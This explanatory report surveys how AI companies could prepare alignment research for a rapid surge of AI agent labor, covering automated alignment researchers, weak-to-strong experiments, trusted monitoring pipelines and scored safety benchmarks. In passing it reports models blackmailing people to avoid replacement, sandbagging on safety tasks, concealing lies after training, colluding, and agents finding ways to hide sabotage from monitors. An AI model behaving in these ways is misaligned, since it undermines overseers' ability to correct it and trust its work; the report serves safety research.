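# Preparing alignment research for a sudden surge of AI labor

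## What a surge of AI research labor is and why it could be wasted

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers look for ways to train models to be honest and follow instructions, check whether the training worked, and limit the damage if it did not. They aim to do this for future models as well as current ones. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that every system in a chain of AI systems has to stay honest and steerable, because each generation will help build the next.

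AI companies expect AI agents to do a growing share of alignment research. If the agents improve quickly, the labor available for this research could multiply within months. In this report, "labor surge" means such a rapid, large increase. To turn that labor into research, agents also need clearly specified problems, computers to run experiments on, and people who can tell sound results from mistaken ones. A company that lacks these when the surge comes may have many agents with little to do, or many results that nobody can check.

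### What a research project consists of

A project starts with a question, such as whether a model that has learned to admit small mistakes will also admit serious ones. For the experiment, the team trains one copy of the model on examples of admitted mistakes and leaves another copy alone. It then gives both copies programming work in which errors are easy to hide, and counts how often each reports its own errors. In the analysis, the team compares the counts, works out whether chance could explain the difference, and reads some of the transcripts for other explanations, such as the trained copy having picked up a habit of apologizing for everything.

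Every stage requires judgment. Researchers have to decide whether the question is worth a month of work, whether the count measures honesty at all, whether to believe the result, and what to try next. They call this judgment research taste, and they have written little of it down.

An AI research agent is a language model with access to a computer. It can read and write files, run programs, start training runs and inspect the results. It takes a step, reads what happened and chooses the next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or exhausts its budget. With most agents today, a person sets the question, and the agent writes the code, runs the experiment and does part of the analysis. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that also proposes the experiments and needs little or no human help.

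How far such an agent can go depends a good deal on whether anyone can grade its work. Building a monitor, a second model that reads what an agent has done and flags sabotage, is a scored task, meaning a program can grade the result. Researchers plant sabotage in some of the transcripts, and the program counts how much of it the monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. An agent can try hundreds of monitor designs and keep whatever raises the score. The early experiments with automated alignment researchers relied on scored tasks.

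Suppose a model used to lie in tests but stopped after some training. Determining whether it has become honest or has learned to recognize tests is a hard-to-supervise task, because there are no clear evaluation criteria and human judgment is systematically flawed. An honest model and a model that hides its lies well give the same answers, so a reviewer who relies on those answers will err toward trust every time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, noted that models trained out of bad behavior sometimes learn to conceal it better, and that research has to some extent confirmed this.

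Cotra expects AI systems to be much better at work where one can quickly recognize success. Programming is the standard example, because developers can train a model on whether the code ran, and that signal is hard to fake. She is still fairly hopeful about alignment, because much of safety research resembles ordinary machine learning research, and the friends of hers who get the biggest speedups from AI are safety researchers. This is encouraging for the daily work, but it doesn't make the hard-to-supervise part any easier. The team in the example above would write ordinary code and start ordinary training runs, but would still be left with a question about honesty that no program can grade.

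### Why the labor would come late

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed using AI to do alignment research. His essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that researchers could aim to build an AI system good enough at alignment research to speed it up, and aligned enough for people to rely on its help, instead of trying to solve alignment for every future system. The AI system they built could then work on aligning its more capable successors. Leike's argument depends on the claim that checking research is easier than doing it, which would let people supervise work they would have been slow to produce themselves.

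An AI that can do alignment research can very probably do other AI research too, because the daily work is similar. Useful labor for alignment would therefore arrive late, at about the time AI begins to speed up its own development and the time left for preparation is shrinking.

Cotra calls this period "crunch time". She says it begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at a leading company. Progress that would otherwise have taken ten years or more might then take a year or two, or even six months. On the default path she describes, a superintelligence that nobody can control arrives about 12 months after crunch time begins, and Wiblin's summary of the interview puts the window at "perhaps a year or less". Cotra would much prefer a window of ten years or longer. She proposes moving as much AI labor as possible during the window from making AI more capable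 to protective work, with alignment as the foundation for the rest.

Cotra says the plan assumes that there will be a period when AI systems are capable enough to change safety research but still weak enough to control, that people will notice when it begins, and that it will last at least six months or so. If a system went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. The order in which abilities arrive also matters, because agents could become superb at making the next model learn more efficiently while remaining poor at everything else, including safety research. But Cotra points out that agents good at AI research could also work on filling the gaps in their own abilities, which is one reason she expects labor in crunch time to be worth more than labor before it.

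She thinks the most likely failure is that companies never make the switch. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might put only 100 on safety. Wiblin says no company has committed to a numerical share. Even a company that put most of its agents on alignment would have to find good uses for them at short notice, which raises the question of what it could prepare in advance.

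Cotra's own answer is to do now whatever the AI systems of that time will be comparatively worst at, which mostly means things with inherently long lead times. Her two examples are physical infrastructure, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines against engineered diseases, and social consensus. An idea like a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI progress, and to use computing power for safety in the meantime, takes years to become familiar enough for people to consider it. She does not include alignment research. In most other respects she expects the AI systems of that time to have the advantage, since they will think faster and understand the situation far better than people do now. Taken at face value, this is an argument against detailed preparation, because an agent could improve in an afternoon on research plans that took people all of 2026 to write.

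In the same interview, however, Cotra says that any plan requiring a large corporation to change course abruptly is hard to carry out. She would like companies to increase the computing power they spend on safety gradually, so that the final jump is small. Grants at her own foundation went through two to four layers of approval, a process she says would not suit a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labor. Wiblin adds that a company could use up a short window debating what to do. Organizations and habits of work can therefore create long lead times too, and these affect alignment research as much as anything else.

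Some theoretical work may also be hard to speed up by adding labor. Cotra gives the example of a solution that requires several insights, each depending on the one before. If 100 agents work on the problem, one finds the first insight and all of them move on to the second, but the three or four insights still have to come in order. Any insight that people reach before the surge shortens that sequence.

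### How much research agents already do

AI research labor has grown quickly inside the companies. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company measured 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, whereas in June agents were still doing less work than humans. If alignment teams saw the same growth, a lead who planned in June for a few assistants would have had a small department's worth of labor by the autumn.

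The meaning of that number is less clear. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as more than three days of research output per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully reads it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, which is weak evidence of how many researchers they could replace. The second reading seems right, because the ratio measures effort, so an agent's workday counts the same whether it ends in a result or a failed attempt.

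Success rates are therefore more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involve monitoring a training run (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026), but at only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves a model to its users. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day.

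The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). People tend to delegate what they expect to work, so the rate for all research tasks of that length is probably lower. If researchers delegated harder tasks in October than in March, the doubling also understates the improvement. A project involves many such tasks in sequence. If each of three successive tasks had a 46% chance of succeeding without help, and the chances were independent, all three would succeed only about 10% of the time, and somebody would have to notice and repair the failures in the rest.

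Google DeepMind gave a quite different account that same autumn. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Agents were automating some components with people still involved, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini development, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reported that agents there now control part of the computing budget and choose some of the experiments for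 the next Gemini model. The lab has not disclosed how large that part is, and Kavukcuoglu considers full self-improvement still far away.

An interview remark is weaker evidence than a safety report, and the lab may have changed in the weeks between them. But both could be accurate, because agents can greatly speed up many parts of a project while speeding up the whole project only a little.

It is also uncertain how well any of this carries over to alignment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing data, mostly scores on capability benchmarks, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated, and may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. OpenAI wrote in September that an automated researcher could also do alignment work, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Judging results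 is the hardest part of tasks that are difficult to supervise, so the gains for alignment could well be smaller than the general figures suggest.

### Why fast agents can leave research slow

The work that only people can do limits how much agents can speed up a project. For example, a project might take one researcher ten weeks, three of them spent on tasks that only a person can do for now, such as choosing the question and checking the result. If agents do the other seven weeks of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.7 weeks and the whole project takes 3.7 weeks, which is 2.7 times faster than before. If only one of the original ten weeks required a person, the project would take 1.9 weeks, which is 5.3 times faster.

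In general, if people do a share *h* of the work and agents do the rest *s* times faster, then

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. As *s* grows, the speedup approaches 1/*h* and never passes it.

| Share of the work that people do | Agents 10× faster | Agents 100× faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 30% | 2.7× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
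| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |

With a human share of 30%, making the agents ten times faster again raises the speedup only from 2.7 to 3.3. Cutting that share to 10% while keeping the agents at their current speed nearly doubles the speedup. Running many projects at once doesn't help much either. A researcher who starts the next project while the agents work on the last one loses no time waiting, but each project still takes three weeks of their attention, which limits the speedup to 3.3.

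The human share could also grow during a surge, because agents may produce work that is unfamiliar, badly explained or subtly wrong. If checking it added one week to the three in the example, the project would take 4.7 weeks and the speedup would fall from 2.7 to 2.1. Companies could try to avoid this delay by checking less, but Cotra describes a dilemma in which people either check everything and slow the research down, or stop checking and "hand the AIs the power to take over".

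Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has estimated how much extra safety work a surge might yield. On what he calls a quite optimistic assumption, AI might make the work go three times faster for one year and ten times faster for another. Those two years would produce 13 years' worth of work at the old pace, or 11 more than people would have done anyway. Greenblatt then supposes that half the benefit is lost, because fitting new systems into real projects takes time, safety precautions take effort, and safety work may be harder to accelerate than other research. That leaves about six additional years of work.

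The formula above shows how demanding his assumptions are. To reach a threefold speedup with agents that are ten times faster, a team would have to cut the human share to about 26%. A tenfold speedup with the same agents would require people to do none of the work. With agents a hundred times faster, a tenfold speedup would still require cutting the human share to about 9%, which may not be possible for a research group that reads its own results closely.

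Greenblatt's estimate suggests that if preparation cut the loss from half to a quarter, the surge would yield roughly three more years of alignment research. These numbers are only guesses, but the loss is large under most versions of them, so it is important to understand what causes it.

Researchers disagree about that cause and hold four views about what will run short. Some expect a shortage of scored tasks, so they want people to spend the time before the surge turning alignment problems into tasks a program can grade. Others expect a shortage of working research pipelines and of project proposals detailed enough to hand to an agent, and they want people to build and write these now. A third group worries more about human judgment and the institutions that direct and review research, since neither grows with the number of agents. The most skeptical researchers think trustworthy evidence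 of safety will stay scarce however much research there is, because agents could produce a large body of convincing but mistaken work and lead a company to trust an unsafe model.

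## The view that alignment problems should first be turned into scored tasks

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expect good evaluations to be the limiting factor. Their AI agents have made fast, cheap progress on alignment problems wherever a program could grade the result.

Jan Leike, who proposed automating alignment research in 2022 and now works at Anthropic, argues for much of this view in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. He lists several areas where researchers can already measure progress numerically. Anthropic uses automated auditing for its production models, in which one model puts the model under test in a tempting situation, such as facing imminent shutdown unless it harms someone, and another model grades what it does. In AI control, the study of how to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, agents can attack the safeguards and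 count how often they get through. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimize against it, and revising it until it is hard to game.

Leike finds some evidence for this view in Anthropic's own models. Their auditing scores improved markedly between the Claude releases of May 2025 and those of September and November. He calls the metric very imperfect but says it helped to guide the fixes. Some fixes were simple, such as adding a modest amount of new training data, which essentially eliminated one group of failures in which a model acting on its own does things like blackmailing people to avoid being replaced.

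*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* states an earlier version of the view. It points to fields such as performance optimization, where researchers agree that raising a certain number is probably progress, even though nobody thinks the number is perfect. Because of that agreement, newcomers know what to work on and can tell whether they succeeded. Alignment research has had few such numbers. Agents probably need them even more than newcomers, since they can run experiments all night but have little research taste.

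### The April 2026 weak-to-strong experiment

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study this problem using a stand-in called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model (the teacher) labels training examples for a larger one (the student), and some of the labels are wrong. The student's performance can range from no better than the teacher's to as good as if every label had been correct, depending on how well it uses its earlier training to overcome the errors.

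The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures where a method lands between these outcomes. Let *w* be the teacher's accuracy on test questions kept out of training, *c* the accuracy of a student that learned from correct labels, and *s* the accuracy of a student that learned from the teacher's labels. Then

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as a fully supervised student. If the teacher scored 60% and a fully supervised student scored 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would score 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 would score 79.4%.

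In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times larger. Both are small enough for a training run to finish in under two hours. The team built three datasets of two-way questions, one on which of two chat replies is better, one on whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and one on whether a program is correct. Each dataset had some test questions from the same source as the training data and others from a different or harder source. For math, the training questions came from a general collection and the harder test questions came from recent AIME competitions.

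The agents worked on the chat data. Each had its own isolated computer, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. Each also started with a different, vague direction, and these differences helped. Wen and colleagues removed all the correct labels from the agents' computers. Each agent sent its predictions to a separate server, received a PGR score, and decided for itself what to try next. Repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise its score is called hill-climbing.

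Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favors the agents in some ways. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a validation set, which is used to choose between methods, so some of the 0.97 reflects selection. But selection alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap, and $18,000 is a small sum for a research project.

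### What the agents discovered

Most of the agents' methods were simple, and the authors had expected several of the successful directions to fail. One agent trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. This alone reached a PGR of 0.68. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It involved finding a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates better replies from worse ones, then rewarding the student for giving the same verdict whichever reply came first.

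Wen and colleagues call another method, Overlap Density, "alien", meaning that people would have been unlikely to think of it. It reached 0.75 by discarding labels that do not fit the student's own picture of the data. It works as follows:

1. The student, before any training, reads every example. The program records the vector of numbers that represents each example inside the model, so that similar examples have similar vectors.
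2. The program rates each example on four points: whether a simple classifier trained on other examples can predict the teacher's label from the vector, whether the most similar examples carry the same label, whether many similar examples exist, and whether the teacher was moderately sure of its answer (a probability near 0.11 or 0.89) rather than almost certain or close to guessing.
3. It puts the four ratings on a common scale, adds them with weights, and keeps the top half of the examples while balancing the two possible answers.
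4. It trains the student on that half alone, using the teacher's labels.

The idea behind the filter is that a label is probably an isolated mistake by the teacher if it disagrees with the labels of all similar examples. But if the teacher makes the same mistake on a group of similar examples, most of the wrong labels would pass the filter because they would agree with each other. Human judgment on hard-to-supervise tasks is likely to fail in this systematic way, so a high PGR on this data does not show that the method would help on those tasks.

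Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to the math and coding data, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method carried over well to math, with a PGR of 0.94. On coding its PGR was only 0.47, though that was twice as high as the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on math but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the untrained student's own guesses, which are much less accurate for code. A trial in Anthropic's production training gave no significant gain.

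From these results, Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. People would choose the data, the models and the metric, and agents would do the rest. Anthropic adds that a large enough number of cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste. Alignment teams have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, and working on well-specified problems leaves less time for vaguer and riskier ones. Handing the well-specified problems to agents would let teams pursue more directions and give researchers more time for the vaguer, riskier problems.

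Anthropic also warns that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. Weak-to-strong supervision is a laboratory stand-in with a single clear score, so the obvious next step was to try the approach on failures that occur in real models.

### Ten alignment failures in August 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Most of them already had public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule. For each failure, the team picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed it clearly.

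In each run, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising. In each round, an agent read the survey and the current rankings, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to see. The rules prohibited copying good behavior from a stronger model and training on benchmark questions.

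The score for each failure combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues computed the share of the safety gap that the method closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before),

where 1 is a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would average 40% in the ordinary way, but here it scores zero. An agent therefore cannot win by fixing only the easiest benchmark. Agents that optimized a single benchmark found methods that mostly failed on the others.

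An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the results for each failure. The team later repeated the training on a larger model, and the last column shows how much larger it was.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Methods tried | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 44 | 2× |
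| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 163 | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing | 79% | 151 | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 152 | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 170 | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% | 209 | 3.7× |
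| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 162 | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 200 | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 188 | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | 26% | 221 | 2× |

The agents tried the most methods on sycophancy but closed the smallest share of the gap there. They needed only 44 methods to nearly eliminate reward hacking on its benchmarks. Some failures may be harder to train out of small models in half an hour.

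For each failure, the team also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, which tested the same behavior on different material. For prompt injection, the agents' benchmarks used text tasks, while the hidden one had the model operate software tools. On all ten failures, the model trained with the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used whichever leading method did best on that benchmark to train a larger model, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original. The improvement held in every case. The largest increase in size was from 3 billion parameters to 14 billion, and both models are far smaller than the ones companies worry about. A separate trial on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 produced an auditing score close to the released model's.

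The selected methods also did better on almost every test with Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test for several turns. A judge model scores the worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. The team did not use these scores to select anything, so they are probably the best evidence in the study. They are also less favorable than the benchmark results. In three-turn conversations, the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The deception results show that an agent can solve most of a scored task while the behavior that the task stands for remains common. The method closed 82% of the gap on the agents' benchmarks, but the Petri score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to the safest possible score.

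The training had side effects too. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged math, general knowledge or the ability to follow detailed instructions. But the instruction-following score still fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check missed these drops because it had too few test questions to detect one smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. The earlier version of the paper said the methods preserved general capability, and the later one says they "largely" do.

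### How human researchers compared

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and an average of 2.5 years. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method under the same rules as the agents, and could use AI assistants to search for papers and help with the writing. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks.

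The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The model cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960, plus the graphics processors, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

The size of the agents' advantage looks different depending on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human proposals closed 20% on average. This compares the best method from each run with the average human proposal. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best deception method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

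The two proposals for reducing deception were very similar. Both trained the small model to answer under pressure the way it answers without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The researcher's version concentrated on questions where the model had given in. The agents' version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the user's statement was true, so the model had to learn to check the statement instead of always contradicting the user.

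Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers each submitted one description and never saw a score, so they could not iterate. The score was a geometric mean, so a sound idea that failed to improve one benchmark got zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. An agent that scored zero could see which benchmark was responsible and try again half an hour later. A researcher with the same feedback would have done the same, so the experiment is better evidence of the value of feedback than of who has better ideas.

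The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so measurement noise probably inflates it. If 150 equally good methods were scored with independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true value. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits are much less affected, and the methods still beat the untrained models there. But the human ideas had no comparable advantage from repeated tries. Chen and colleagues add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who would have more time and resources inside a leading company.

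The agents mostly proposed refinements of known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. Judge models rated the winning methods about as novel as the human ideas on both sycophancy (39 versus 36 out of 100) and power seeking (42 versus 41). A good deal of alignment research is useful work of this kind, but the agents had a measure of success and published work to build on, and a new problem may have neither.

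Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

### The call for a general benchmark of safety research

If agents improve at whatever developers can measure, developers need to measure how good agents are at safety research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the field should build one large, widely used benchmark for this. The proposed benchmark, AISafetyResearchBench, would collect scored tasks such as finding a hidden flaw in a model, making a model resist jailbreaks and improving the behavior of small models through training. Because anyone can check the results, people could give such tasks even to agents they do not fully trust.

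The post first compares safety research with capabilities research. Capabilities research already has benchmarks for AI systems that improve other AI systems, and some data companies sell training tasks for this work. For safety research, frmsaul counts at least two small companies and some benchmarks for single areas, such as AuditBench for auditing techniques. Companies also build tasks internally, but outsiders cannot see the scores.

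A public benchmark would show researchers which tasks they can delegate and to which model. It would also give companies a ranking to compete on, which could draw more money into building tasks. It could also help reveal sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently caught its GPT-6 Astra model doing this on safety research tasks. A model that scored well on ordinary machine learning tasks but poorly on safety tasks of similar difficulty would be worth investigating. A low safety score alone would be weaker evidence, since the model might just be bad at the work.

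One objection is that better tools for safety research also speed up capabilities. frmsaul accepts that this has happened before, but expects the added effect to be small because so much money and talent already go into capabilities.

Scored tasks of this type are not hard to set up outside a large company. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol one graphics processor and 12 hours to restore the safety of a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that someone had altered to stop it from refusing harmful requests. The agent could test its work as often as it liked on 338 questions, while another 337 stayed hidden until it had chosen its final version. On the hidden questions, judgments that the model had helped with something harmful fell from 470 of 663 to 1, compared with 26 for Google's official release. Refusals of harmless requests on the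 hidden questions rose from none to 25 of 348, about 7%, which exceeded the limit of five percentage points that Skye and Eam had set. They think that metrics poorly represent important aspects of alignment, perhaps most of them.

### Problems that have no score yet

Chen and colleagues acknowledge similar limits to their results, which cover failures that people already know how to measure. Some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve. Even a good benchmark is only a proxy for how a model behaves in deployment. The team also did not test whether the improvements last through the extensive further training on other tasks that production models would normally undergo.

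The speed of the agents also depends on short experiments. Five agents working for 48 hours can make 150 attempts at about an hour and a half each. But some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and if each attempt took 48 hours, the same agents would finish only five. Chen and colleagues worry that slow feedback like this could cause alignment to fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. People preparing for a surge could look for quick tests that predict the results of slow ones, but finding them would itself take many slow experiments.

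Agents still seem to need human help to write good evaluations, which is a good reason to prepare them in advance. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied people and research agents building benchmarks together, and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the idea. The August study also relied heavily on earlier human work. Most of its benchmarks came from papers that other groups had published over several years, and the team read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before admitting each benchmark. A surge lasting a year would leave little time to build such a collection from scratch.

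It is harder to say what to build for tasks that people cannot grade reliably. Leike writes that his team spent a good part of 2025 on such hard tasks without much progress, and does not really know why. He warns that once models act in ways people no longer understand, optimizing them will feel like hill-climbing on an evaluation "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He still thinks automation can go far, because decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time. That fraction may understate their importance, since a short decision about what to measure can determine whether months of agent work are useful.

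Wen and colleagues' more ambitious answer is that if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, people could use it to train AI systems to judge things that have no score, such as whether a research project is well planned. But researchers would need to know that the method still works where they have no correct labels, and they can't compute PGR without those labels. They could test the method on many fields that do have labels and hope that it also works on those that don't. On coding, one method lost half its PGR and the other did worse than the weak teacher, which suggests that researchers would need to test many more than three datasets.

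## The view that pipelines and project proposals should be built now

A company could enter a surge with excellent benchmarks and still lose months building the software that uses them and deciding which projects to run. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and builds tools to monitor them, argued in April 2025 that people should do this work beforehand. His *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* covers monitoring and computer security as well as alignment research.

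Hobbhahn thinks a span of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI becomes the best or the worst technology people have ever built. He expects events to grow more chaotic as capabilities accelerate, so anything researchers settle beforehand leaves them more time for other decisions during that span. He imagines the labor coming from AI systems about as productive as a top researcher at a leading AI company. The company could run thousands of copies and, he hopes, still monitor and control each one, because none would be much more capable than a person.

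He thinks simply telling such a system to "solve alignment" would be a bad plan. The instruction is too vague, and the company would need some reason to trust the system with the job. People who hadn't already thought about how to judge a plan might be unable to tell whether the system's answer was good. More labor also wouldn't remove every delay. A safety method that needs a very large training run may have to wait for computers that other teams want, and persuading the company to provide them takes time.

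### From a new model to a safety gain

Hobbhahn distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI carries it out, adapting the steps to each case. In research automation, AI also does a growing share of the work of coming up with ideas and choosing experiments. In 2025, he believed people could already automate many safety pipelines, but doubted that models were good enough to automate research.

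His main example of a pipeline is trusted monitoring, in which a model that people have good reason to trust reads the work of one they trust less. Before a new model is ready, the safety team builds tests for collusion (whether one model would cover for another) and for serious misalignment. It finds a way to detect sandbagging, such as extra training that brings out abilities the model was hiding. It also prepares some useful work for the model, such as red-teaming, the search for ways to defeat a safeguard. When the model arrives, the team does the following:

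1. It checks that the model is not sandbagging on the tests.
2. It uses the collusion tests to decide whether the model can serve as a trusted monitor. If not, it checks that a smaller model it already trusts can monitor the new one.
3. It runs the tests for serious misalignment.
4. It puts the model to work on the prepared procedure, with a trusted monitor watching.

Suppose the pipeline has each new model attack the company's current monitor. The previous model found 50 ways to hide sabotage from it, and the new one finds 80. The team trains the monitor on the 30 new attacks, confirms that it now catches similar unseen attacks, and has a better monitor within days. Without the pipeline, the team would spend that time working out how to test the new model. Hobbhahn compares such pipelines to coding tools such as Cursor, which improve on the day a new model comes out.

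Research automation would develop more gradually. Hobbhahn expects agents to progress from well-defined 30-minute projects to four-hour ones, then to loosely defined projects of a day or more, and finally to months of independent work with ideas as good as a top researcher's. Going by OpenAI's October results, agents seem to be around the four-hour stage, at least on tasks researchers choose to delegate.

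### What to automate first, and what to write down

The sandbagging check comes first in the example because the other test results mean little unless researchers can assume the model isn't sandbagging. Hobbhahn thinks most arguments for a model's safety rest on a stack of assumptions like this one, and he would automate the work at the bottom of the stack first. For instance, researchers need ways to measure and reduce a model's ability to recognize tests before they rely on alignment tests. A team that automated the alignment tests first would get many results it could not trust.

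He also wants people to use AI for each job as soon as a model can do it. He expects AI to do much of the technical work on tests and monitors before it can help much with threat modeling (working out how a system could cause harm). A team that waited for one model that could do every job would waste the months in between. The next model would also be less safe, because its developers would lack safety methods they could already have had.

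As experiments get easier to run, choosing them becomes a larger part of a researcher's job. Hobbhahn suggests that, in fields where automation will probably have a strong effect, researchers spend a meaningful share of their time writing proposals instead of carrying them out. A proposal written for an agent has to spell out what a supervisor would otherwise explain along the way. For example, a proposal to study whether a model that admits small mistakes also admits serious ones would name the models and the training examples, define an unreported error, and state what result would count against the idea. A large stock of proposals helps most when the projects are independent, because people can't specify much beyond the next step when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

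### The $1 billion question

Some safety methods give a small improvement and then stop helping. A company can write a clearer description of how its model should behave, but using a hundred times more computing power on that description would achieve little. Hobbhahn is looking for methods that keep improving predictably with more computing power, as language models do with more training. He asks which safety method would give a predictable increase in safety if people spent $1 billion of computing on it.

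He suggests using small, focused organizations to look for an answer. A funder might give an organization $2.5 million, with $1 million for staff and $1.1 million for experiments. The remaining $400,000 would pay for a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the one before, from $6,300 to $200,000. If safety improved steadily along the series, the funder would pay for larger runs. If it didn't, the organization would close or try again with a similar budget. The series covers five doublings, and reaching a $1 billion run would take about 12 more. The trend could break at any of them, so even a very good result would justify only the next few steps.

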